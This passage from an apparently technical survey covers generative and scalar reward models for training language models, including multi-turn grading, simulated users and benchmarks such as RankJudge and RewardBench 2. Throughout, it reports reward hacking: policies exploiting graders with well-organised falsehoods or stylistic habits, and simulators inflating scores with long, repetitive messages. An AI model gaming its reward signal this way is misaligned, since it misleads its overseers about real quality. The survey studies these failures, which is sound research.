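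The researchers built a 16-billion-parameter grader this way, using about 8,000 examples, and trained an 8-billion-parameter creative-writing model against it. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* reports that policies trained with the method were more stable, gamed the grader less, and gave better answers in creative writing, safety and reasoning. The method cannot remove every opportunity for flattery, because the grader still reads the response when it applies the principles. A vague principle such as "be engaging" is easy to interpret generously.

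Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, tested the same change of order. They first had a large model, Qwen3-Max, grade responses using criteria written either before or after it read each response. Writing the criteria beforehand raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, by 1.0 with four, and by 1.5 with six. The researchers attribute the trend to consistency, which matters more when there are more responses to compare. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, so the number of responses may not explain the trend.

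They then trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to write criteria and apply them, with a separate reward for each skill. For every prompt, the grader wrote four sets of criteria. Under each set, it graded the preferred response twice and the rejected response twice. The reward for a set of criteria was the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scored higher. For example, if the preferred response got 8 and 6 and the rejected one got 7 and 5, the preferred response scored higher in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria received 0.75. The reward for each grading was the share of its own comparisons in which the preferred response scored higher. The grading that gave the preferred response an 8 would receive 1, and the one that gave it a 6 would receive 0.5.

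Hu and colleagues also trained policies with the resulting grader, which used criteria fixed in advance, and with a comparison grader that wrote its criteria after reading each response. Both policies started from Qwen3-8B and trained for 250 steps with eight responses per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests graded by a language model, the starting model scored 66.5. The policy trained with fixed criteria scored 77.6, and the policy trained with the comparison grader scored 72.1. In creative writing, the score rose from 14.4 to 49.1 with fixed criteria and to 39.9 with the comparison grader. With four responses per prompt, the advantages of fixed criteria were smaller, at 4.7 and 5.3 points respectively.

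These results support the remedy more strongly than principle drift as the explanation. Criteria that varied at random between responses would add noise to the reward, and removing it would help the policy learn, whereas criteria that shifted in each response's favour would add a bias the policy could exploit. Hu and colleagues' benchmark gains fit either account. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether criteria written after reading a response tend to favour the features it happens to have.

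Fixing the criteria in advance also has a drawback, because a rubric written from the question alone can omit something essential (*RubricArmor*, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, the rubric checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a response that does so but adds a factual error still earns full reward. Hu and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting their grader adjust a score for something the criteria had missed. This can catch an unforeseen mistake, but it also lets the response influence the standards again.

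### Does a correct verdict show correct reasoning?

DeepSeek-GRM and CE-RM both learn from whether they score the right response highest. With two responses, a random guess is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the written reasoning is sound.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a grader's correct verdict came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a data set in which people explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each grader's critique with the human one. The share was 26 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself the grader, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small model trained as a grader. On maths problems, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

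One of their examples compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. The grader chose the right one because it was better organised, and wrote that both were accurate. The human annotator chose it because the other contained historical errors. That grader would choose wrongly if the inaccurate account were better organised. The percentages also include critiques that were true but missed the main point, and a critique can differ from one person's explanation without being wrong.

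This matters for policy training because a policy can learn to produce one feature without others that usually accompany it. If good answers in the training data tend to be well organised, a grader can get most comparisons right by looking at organisation. A policy can then learn to produce well-organised falsehoods. Wang, Liu and colleagues similarly argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that training graders only for correct verdicts makes them generalise less well when they supply rewards.

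### Training on human critiques

Asking another language model whether a critique is sound proved unreliable. On 49 examples that Wang and colleagues labelled for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, GPT-5 mini was right 49 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86 per cent when it instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The researchers used this comparison in the reward. A wrong verdict received 0 and a correct one received 1, plus a bonus if the overlap with the human critique exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

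They measured overlap with the F1 score, which balances the share of the human's points that the grader mentions against the share of the grader's points that the human also made. Rewarding only the first share tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a grader can cover more of the human's points by listing every complaint it can think of. With the combined reward, two small models graded better than they did with rewards for verdicts alone, and stayed consistently ahead after about 70 training steps.

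Human critiques are expensive, and most preference data sets contain none. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a human critique would have produced, and used its predictions for the data without human critiques. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the grader's critiques change as the grader learns. The results were comparable to those from training with human critiques for every example.

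A single number cannot tell a grader what was wrong with its critique, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this with an assistant model called MetaCritic, which they used only during training. MetaCritic lists the key points that a sound critique of two particular responses should cover, then marks each as matched, missing or incorrect in the grader's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the number of points in each category, the quality score is

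$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets two points right, misses one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. If it had omitted the misstated point, it would have scored 4/6, or about 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission. As in the previous method, only critiques with the correct verdict receive this extra reward.

Li and colleagues also used the marks to train on examples where every sampled grading was wrong. GRPO normally gets no training signal from these, because all the rewards are equal. In EnGRICH, the grader gets the key points and its marks for one failed attempt, and tries again without being told which response is better. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one, so the group includes a success to learn from. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had human critiques. Training improved both starting models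 on all seven benchmarks, and the resulting graders did better overall than those trained with MetaRM.

### Supervising each step of a verdict

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, supervised the steps between reading the responses and choosing a winner. Their grader, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric for each pair of responses, compares the two on each criterion, allowing ties, and then gives a final verdict.

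A separate model, called a probe, checks the grader's decisions on individual criteria. It receives the prompt, both responses and one criterion, but not the grader's final verdict, so it cannot simply copy it. The grader's reward is 1 for a correct final verdict, plus the share of its criterion decisions that match the probe's. For example, if the grader correctly picks response A and marks A as the winner on all four criteria, but the probe gives two to A, one to B and marks the fourth as a tie, the reward is 1.5 instead of 2, not counting a small reward for format.

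To improve the rubrics, Chen and colleagues used reference rubrics written by a much larger model. During training, they recalculated the probability of each token in the grader's evaluation with the reference rubric added to its prompt. Where the reference rubric made a token more likely, training reinforced that token. The finished grader works without the reference rubric or this recalculation.

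The researchers tested 4-billion-parameter versions against human explanations from HelpSteer3. The middle column measures how well the rubric matched the human's reasons, and the last column measures accuracy on the criteria that matched.

| Training | Correct final verdict (%) | Match with human reasons (%) | Correct criterion decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
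| Then rewards for the final verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the final verdict improved the verdicts but made the reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues call this rationalisation: the grader picks a winner, perhaps from length or style, and then adjusts its judgments on the criteria to match. The probe did most to correct those judgments, and the reference rubrics did most to help the grader choose relevant criteria. About a third of the full version's decisions on the criteria were still wrong. The measures also rely on a Qwen model to interpret the human explanations, and another Qwen model wrote the grader's training examples, so similarities between the two models could have raised the scores somewhat.

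STEP-GRM still writes its rubric after reading both responses, so it does not prevent principle drift. Developers could in theory fix the criteria in advance and use STEP-GRM to control how the grader applies them.

Chen and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter version to choose the better responses for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model averaged 48.8 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 40.3 before training and 47.1 when the best rival graders chose the responses. The comparison did not include a grader trained only on final verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. They trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model could not keep producing new responses and finding ones that the grader overrated.

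## How a multi-turn conversation is graded

Most of the graders described so far score one answer to one prompt. In a conversation, a reply that looks good by itself can contradict an earlier one or ignore an instruction from the user's first message. Each reply also affects what the user writes next. Developers therefore have to decide how much of the conversation to show the grader, and which of the policy's replies the score should reinforce.

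### Next reply, every turn or whole conversation

In next-reply grading, the conversation so far comes from a data set and the policy writes only the next reply. The grader reads the history and the new reply, and assigns the whole reward to that reply. This is ordinary GRPO with a long prompt. All the sampled replies share one history, so their scores are easy to compare. But the conversation doesn't continue after the policy's reply, so a reply that pleases the user now and would cause confusion two turns later still gets full reward.

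In turn-by-turn grading, the policy holds a conversation, usually with another language model playing the user. The grader scores each reply based on the conversation so far, so each reply can have its own reward. This method can undervalue replies whose benefit only appears later. For example, a clarifying question may receive a low reward even if a good answer three turns later depends on it.

In whole-conversation grading, the grader reads the finished conversation and gives it one score. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, had two language models score each conversation from 0 to 10 against a rubric, and used the average as the reward. The graders also read a description of the user's goal, which the policy could not see, so they could judge whether the user achieved it. Under ordinary GRPO, every reply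 in a conversation then receives the same advantage, so training makes a reply more or less likely according to how the whole conversation scored, even when that reply was much better or worse than the rest.

Scoring only the end of a conversation can also distort the turns before it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on maths and coding problems that a user reveals piece by piece. They argue that rewarding only a correct final answer encourages a model to attempt a full solution at every turn, and that its early guesses later mislead it. They therefore withheld part of the problem in some conversations and rewarded the model for declining to answer. The rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. A program could calculate those rewards, but a grader that judges only the outcome of a conversation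 could create the same incentive to answer too early.

### A limit set in turn 1 and broken in turn 3

Suppose the customer with the late refund writes in turn 1 that they want the money back on their card and will not accept a voucher. Turn 2 deals with the damaged parcel. In turn 3 they ask for the quickest way to settle everything, and the assistant gives friendly, well-organised instructions for claiming a voucher. The rubric gives 5 points for answering the question, 3 for clear steps and 4 for respecting any limits the user has set.

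A grader with the full history withholds the 4 points, but one given only turn 3 has no basis for doing so because the limit doesn't appear in that turn. The table compares this reply with one that explains the card refund correctly but in muddled steps.

| Reply in turn 3 | Grader sees turn 3 only | Grader sees all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher, clear steps | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Card refund, muddled steps | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

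If the reward model is given only turn 3, GRPO makes the voucher reply more likely, whereas with the full history it makes the card refund more likely.

If the reward is the average over all three turns and the first two replies are perfect, the conversation with the voucher scores 0.89 and the one with the card refund 0.92. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03, and in a ten-turn conversation it would be less than 0.01. Small differences in other turns could easily outweigh the broken limit. GRPO would also make the two perfect replies in the voucher conversation less likely, because they share its lower score. Developers could extend the veto from *V-Rubrics* to the whole conversation, but a false alarm would then do even more harm.

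### Passing reward back to individual turns

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of dividing reward among turns. They built eight environments in which a model talks to a simulated user, for example to work out travel preferences, argue for a claim or guess what the user is thinking of. Each environment uses rules to assign a reward $r_t$ after turn $t$, so the results are about dividing credit, not the quality of a grader.

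GRPO needs one score for each conversation of $T$ turns. The researchers either added up the turn rewards or used reward-to-go, which discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{r2g}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, a conversation whose only point comes in turn 1 has a reward-to-go of 1, and one whose only point comes in turn 4 has 0.51. The undiscounted sum is 1 for both.

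They also varied the reward that each turn receives. The simplest scheme treats all turns in a conversation equally, as ordinary GRPO does. Another gives each turn a reward-to-go, which counts only the rewards from that turn onwards and discounts later ones. With a discount factor of 0.8, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for three turns become 0.64, 0.8 and 1. A third scheme rescales every turn's reward to between 0.5 and 1, so a turn that earned nothing still gets some reward. The table gives average performance over the eight environments for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

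| Reward for each turn | Score for the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Rescaled | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Equal | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

Scoring the conversation by reward-to-go instead of the sum improved both models' results by about 0.06. None of the more elaborate schemes for rewarding individual turns beat giving every turn the same reward. When the researchers used the raw turn rewards, training collapsed because most turns earned nothing, even though many of them were useful. In the guessing game, for example, a good question rules out wrong answers but earns no reward.

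Reward-to-go favours conversations that make progress early, which suits a booking task better than it suits safety principles. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the penalty for dangerous advice in turn 5 would be only 41 per cent of the penalty for the same advice in turn 1.

Distinguishing between turns can help when there is a reliable measure of what each one did. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents that change records in a database, so a program can check after each action whether the records have moved closer to the correct final state. Every turn receives the advantage of its conversation, $A_i$, and harmful turns receive an extra penalty:

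$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \min(r_t,\, 0)$$

If a successful conversation has an advantage of 1.2 and one action set the task back by 0.5, that action gets an advantage of 0.7. Helpful actions get no bonus, because making progress does not prove that an action was the best one available. With this penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model learned faster and reached a higher reward than with ordinary GRPO, while a 32-billion-parameter model gained less. *LOGIGEN* measures the harm directly, whereas Qian and colleagues had to estimate each turn's contribution from a formula. Open-ended dialogue has no database to compare, so the grader itself would have to identify the turn that broke a principle.

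### Can graders find the faulty turn?

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, a benchmark released in May 2026, tested whether graders can do this. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's financial filing. One conversation contains a single planted flaw in a single assistant turn. The other puts the assistant in a similar situation, which it handles well, so the topic and the user's questions do not give the answer away. There are seven types of flaw:

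- contradicting an earlier, correct claim
- evading the question with peripheral details
- burying the answer in a muddled structure
- inventing an answer that the document does not contain
- forgetting an instruction from an earlier turn
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the document answers

The voucher reply is an example of a forgotten instruction.

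A grader gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In a five-turn conversation, a random guess would get all three right one time in 70, compared with one time in two for the better conversation alone.

GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs and then checked them with access to the intended location of each flaw. It rejected pairs in which the flaw was in the wrong turn or the document did not support some other claim, which left 821. The researchers dropped 118 pairs that all the graders got right or all got wrong, because these could not distinguish between graders. They also labelled 120 pairs by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or mislabelled. Most of these were among the hardest pairs, so they cut the hardest 5 per cent as well. The final benchmark has 652 pairs.

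Tang and colleagues rated 21 graders with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each attempt as a match between a grader and a pair of conversations. The ratings ran from 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a pair rated halfway between them, the Bradley-Terry model gives Gemini a 97 per cent chance of getting all three parts right and gpt-oss-20b a 3 per cent chance. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, reached 1,695 at less than a tenth of Gemini's cost per pair.

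The weaker graders also blamed too many flaws on evasion, with an excess of up to 41.6 percentage points among the lowest-ranked. The weakest graders underreported unnecessary refusals by about 18 points and missing clarifying questions by about 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type. Evasion is probably an easy default because its description fits almost any disappointing answer. A developer who used such a grader to teach a policy when to ask questions would often reinforce the wrong behaviour. This bias does not explain all of the difference between graders. When the researchers stopped requiring the type of flaw, the ranking barely changed, so the weaker graders were also worse at finding the faulty conversation or turn.

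Tang and colleagues tried four rewritten prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, including hints about the types of flaw and a request for step-by-step reasoning, but none brought it up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Graders also did better on conversations they had written themselves. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 hardly changed. This is a concern for training because the grader and the policy often come from the same family. *RankJudge* may also overstate how well graders would work in training, because its flaws are planted in advance, whereas a policy under training would tend towards the flaws its grader overlooks.

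### Criteria for a particular conversation

Even a grader that reads the full history needs criteria that suit the conversation. HealthBench, the medical benchmark, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, explains that language models generated most of the conversations and filters checked them for realism and consistency. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties then wrote the rubrics. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries positive or negative points and covers something specific, such as a fact, an instruction to follow or a warning to seek urgent care.

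HealthBench also uses criteria that work more like principles. In a subset of 3,671 conversations, graders apply 34 shared criteria for critical behaviour, such as referring emergencies. Several physicians validated these criteria. The model under test writes only the reply to the user's last message, so HealthBench is a form of next-reply grading. It can test whether a model uses what a patient said three messages ago, but not whether the model would have asked the right question at that point.

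Some qualities of a conversation are hard to put into criteria at all. The StepFun-Audio Team, in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes a model that listens to speech and answers in text. Training it only on questions with checkable answers had made it accurate but terse and mechanical, especially in long conversations. The team therefore added a generative grader, which reads the dialogue history $\mathcal{H}$, the policy's reply $y$, a reference reply $y^{\text{ref}}$ to the same history and, for some examples, a rubric $c$:

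$$g = \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H},\, y,\, y^{\text{ref}};\, c), \qquad r = \phi(g)$$

The judgment $g$ places the policy's reply on a scale of several levels relative to the reference, and $\phi$ turns that level into a reward. The rubric covers explicit requirements, such as a format, a persona or an instruction from an earlier turn. When the aim is natural or well-judged conversation, the grader compares the two replies without a rubric. The team trained on both kinds of example together, because training on one kind and then the other made the model forget what it had learned from the first.

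On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of spoken multi-turn dialogue, the new model scored 41.2, compared with 24.6 for its predecessor. The team had also changed the earlier stages of training and added many multi-turn examples, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the grader.

A fixed rubric has another limitation in long conversations, because what the user needs can change. Somebody in distress may want reassurance at first, then help making sense of what happened, and finally practical advice. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn. Each rubric covers cognitive empathy (understanding the user's situation), affective empathy (acknowledging their feelings) and proactive empathy (helping them to move forward). The rubric model chooses a weight $w_d$ for each dimension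 $d$ and writes specific criteria for it. If $\bar{s}_d$ is a reply's average score on those criteria, the reward is

$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

For a user facing a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40 for cognitive, 0.35 for affective and 0.25 for proactive empathy. A reply that scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, in that order, would get a weighted score of about 0.69. If the user were blaming themselves and the weights changed to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the same reply scores would give 0.60.

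The rubric model was trained first on 1,500 example rubrics, then through reinforcement learning on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. The reward was higher for rubrics that favoured the preferred reply and for weights that matched the kind of support in that reply. After the second stage, affective empathy had the largest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8.

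The researchers then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users. On SentientBench, a test of supportive dialogue, the trained policy scored 91.4, compared with 79.0 for the best earlier method. Varying the rubric's weights and criteria both mattered. The score fell to 64.2 with equal weights for the three dimensions, to 41.6 with a fixed set of criteria, and to 22.9 when the earlier method's scalar reward model replaced the rubrics.

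The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. On a second benchmark, EMPA, the policy scored 95.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and 38.4 when GPT-5.5 was. The grader during training was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a judge from the same family may favour the same kinds of reply. GPT-5.5 still rated the new policy above the earlier ones. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology also preferred it, choosing its reply 51.5 per cent of the time when comparing three policies.

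The rubric model's input omits the reply it will help to grade, which avoids the principle drift described in the previous section. The input does include the policy's earlier replies, so a policy could in principle learn to steer a conversation towards states where the next rubric is easy to satisfy. Huang and colleagues did not test for this, and their training lasted only 100 steps.

### The simulated user as a second weak point

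Live conversations with people are slow and expensive, and an undertrained model could harm them, so developers usually simulate the user. The policy can then raise its reward without helping real users, either by exploiting the grader or by adapting to habits that only the simulated user has.

*LOGIGEN* shows the second problem clearly because its reward comes from a database check rather than a language model's opinion. *LOGIGEN* trained two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, one at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's wording very predictable, and the other at 1.0, which makes it more varied. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the user instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 steps and then fell sharply, which even a perfectly accurate grader would not have prevented. The agent's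 score never declined with the original simulator, so a test with that simulator would not have revealed the problem. The agent trained with the more varied user kept its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

Suh and colleagues measured the effect on real people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same graders and varied only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. 283 people then each wrote something with the help of two of the assistants and chose the better reply at every turn.

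| Assistant | Score with role-playing user (0–100) | Score with learned user (0–100) | People preferring it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that same simulator, but people were no more likely to choose the trained assistant than the untrained one. The gain was only 12 points with the learned user, which was an earlier sign of the problem. Testing a policy with a simulator it was not trained with is therefore an easy but incomplete check. Making the learned simulator larger significantly improved the assistant, presumably because the larger version imitated real users more closely, but making the role-playing model larger did not.

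Language models tend to be too cooperative when they play users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real users on a customer-service benchmark with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real users and 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading commercial models played the user. The researchers then trained their own simulator to show behaviour such as changing requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 across nine simulators that neither group had trained with. The researchers did not test these agents with people.

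A simulated user can be too helpful for one task and not helpful enough for another. In two of Qian and colleagues' games, trained models did better with real people than with GPT-4o as the user. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints.

A simulator trained to be more realistic can itself learn to hack its reward. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to imitate human speakers, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the grader. The models raised their scores by writing very long messages, asking needless clarifying questions and repeating recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets within one message. A reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive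 to use in training.

### Over-optimisation in live conversations

Few studies track over-optimisation in multi-turn conversations. Most experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, score one response to a fixed prompt. *LOGIGEN* is one exception, but its reward comes from a program.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide another exception in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They use a scalar reward model, trained on psychologists' preferences, to train a policy that plays a counsellor. In each training conversation, the policy writes up to four replies to a patient played by another language model. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and every reply receives the average score as its reward.

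Multi-turn training had much the same outcome as next-reply training. The reward kept rising, while the score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, rose at first and then fell. Several of the same habits returned, including asking several questions in one reply and offering the patient a choice of options. There had been some reason to expect multi-turn training to be safer. In the team's earlier single-reply runs, the policy had learned to begin about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay", and a reward model that sees the policy's own earlier replies might detect and penalise such a habit.

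Neither exception involves a grader that reads written principles and reasons about them. Suh and colleagues trained on whole conversations with rubric-based graders and found that a large gain in reward can bring no benefit to users. But they asked people to compare only the finished assistants, so their study cannot show whether the assistant had been better earlier in training.

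## Generative and scalar reward models compared

Comparisons between scalar and generative reward models are often lopsided because the generative grader is usually much larger. Results are closer when both kinds start from the same base model and use the same training data. Scalar models take little compute to run, are consistent, and are often good at recognising correct answers. Generative models perform well across a wider range of subjects and adapt more easily to new rules.

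### Accuracy with the same base model and data

Liu and colleagues ran such a test alongside DeepSeek-GRM. They trained every grader from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data wherever the format allowed. The scalar model used the Bradley-Terry loss. A pairwise model read two responses together and gave one number, whose sign indicated the better one. Another model wrote a critique of each response, and a scalar layer then turned the response and critique into a score. The table gives accuracy in per cent and also includes Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model trained on other data.

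| Grader | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise scalar | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Critique, then scalar score | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one grading | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 gradings, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
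| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference uses choices collected from the public, PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers, and RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two models have similar averages but very different strengths. On pairs of responses that tested harmlessness, the scalar model was right 51.0 per cent of the time, close to chance, while DeepSeek-GRM was right 76.1 per cent of the time. The scalar model was slightly ahead on helpfulness pairs, at 83.0 per cent against 80.5, and much further ahead on programming problems, at 68.8 per cent against 50.1.

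Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features that tend to accompany correct answers, whereas a generative grader has to solve the problem and may be unable to. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer for comparison, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6 per cent. It therefore struggled there mostly because it could not solve the problems, a weakness that matters less in dialogue than in maths or coding.

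The overall ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper seems to have swapped the RewardBench totals of the scalar and pairwise models. The scalar model's category scores average 87.1, which the paper lists as the pairwise model's total, and the pairwise model's category scores average 81.7. If the category scores are right, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0, level with a single grading by DeepSeek-GRM.

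*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al.) reports that scalar reward models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models improved little even at 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

Large generative graders seem to do better than scalar models on long documents. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested graders on research reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. They compared only reports of similar length, so a preference for longer text would not help. The generative grader Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.9, and the best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.8. But Prometheus, a generative grader with 7 billion parameters, scored only 36.4, below most scalar models of similar size. The reference rankings also came largely from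 two language models grading with rubrics, which may have helped graders that work similarly.

### Why a high RewardBench score can mislead

The Skywork model in the first table had the highest RewardBench score but the lowest average. On both PPE sets it was right 56.6 per cent of the time, not far above chance. One reason is that a scalar model can learn features that separate the pairs in RewardBench without learning what people prefer elsewhere. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, many of those pairs come from existing chat benchmarks, coding pairs set a correct program against a buggy one, and safety pairs test whether a model should have refused.

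Style is one such feature. *RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. In its easy pairs, the correct answer also has the more elaborate presentation. In its hard pairs, a short correct answer competes with a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. Yu and colleagues report that a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly in 89.3 per cent of easy pairs but only 52.6 per cent of hard ones. The same model scores 93.1 on RewardBench.

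Better training can reduce this problem without any written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines quick scalar scores with slower written assessments, lists results for several existing scalar models. An updated version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and 70.0 on RM-Bench. A newer Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters scored 93.7 and 82.6. RewardBench hardly distinguishes between the two, although the newer model is much better at ignoring style.

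### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are messages from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, so a grader is less likely to have had them in its training data. For most prompts, the grader must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average instead of 50. The benchmark adds tests of factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", and questions with several equally good answers. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

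| Grader | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (generative) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |

In these published results, a Skywork scalar model with 8 billion parameters has a higher average score than several much larger generative graders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was still well ahead in maths, where it could work out the answer. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, so the table does not show how their much stronger successors would do. The Skywork model's lead also does not extend to every kind of text. On the long research reports it scored 61.6, 17 points behind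 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Following a new principle

RABench, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, contains 1,002 rankings under unfamiliar principles. The 8-billion-parameter RewardAnything scored 81.9 per cent on it, Qwen3-8B without special training scored 71.3 per cent, and three scalar models scored between 63.0 and 71.4 per cent.

GPT-4.1 scored 82.5 per cent, but it was one of four language models whose combined judgments determined the correct rankings. RewardAnything's training data was labelled in much the same way. Two people checked every ranking in the benchmark, which removed clear errors but may not have removed preferences that the four models shared.

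On RM-Bench, the researchers told RewardAnything to put factual correctness ahead of style and length, and reported an overall score of 86.4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recalculated it as 83.1 in *RLBFF*, because the original average had not weighted the four subject areas equally. Even the lower figure is high for a model of this size, and the principle seems to have countered the preference for elaborate answers that lowers scalar models' scores on hard pairs.

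*RLBFF*, from Nvidia, also shows that following a principle does not require written reasoning. The researchers started with annotators' written comments on model responses. A language model turned each comment into principles, each with a yes-or-no verdict, and quoted the words that supported them. For example, a complaint about unexplained code became "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised something similar, which reduced about 1.2 million extracted principles to roughly 100,000.

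They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

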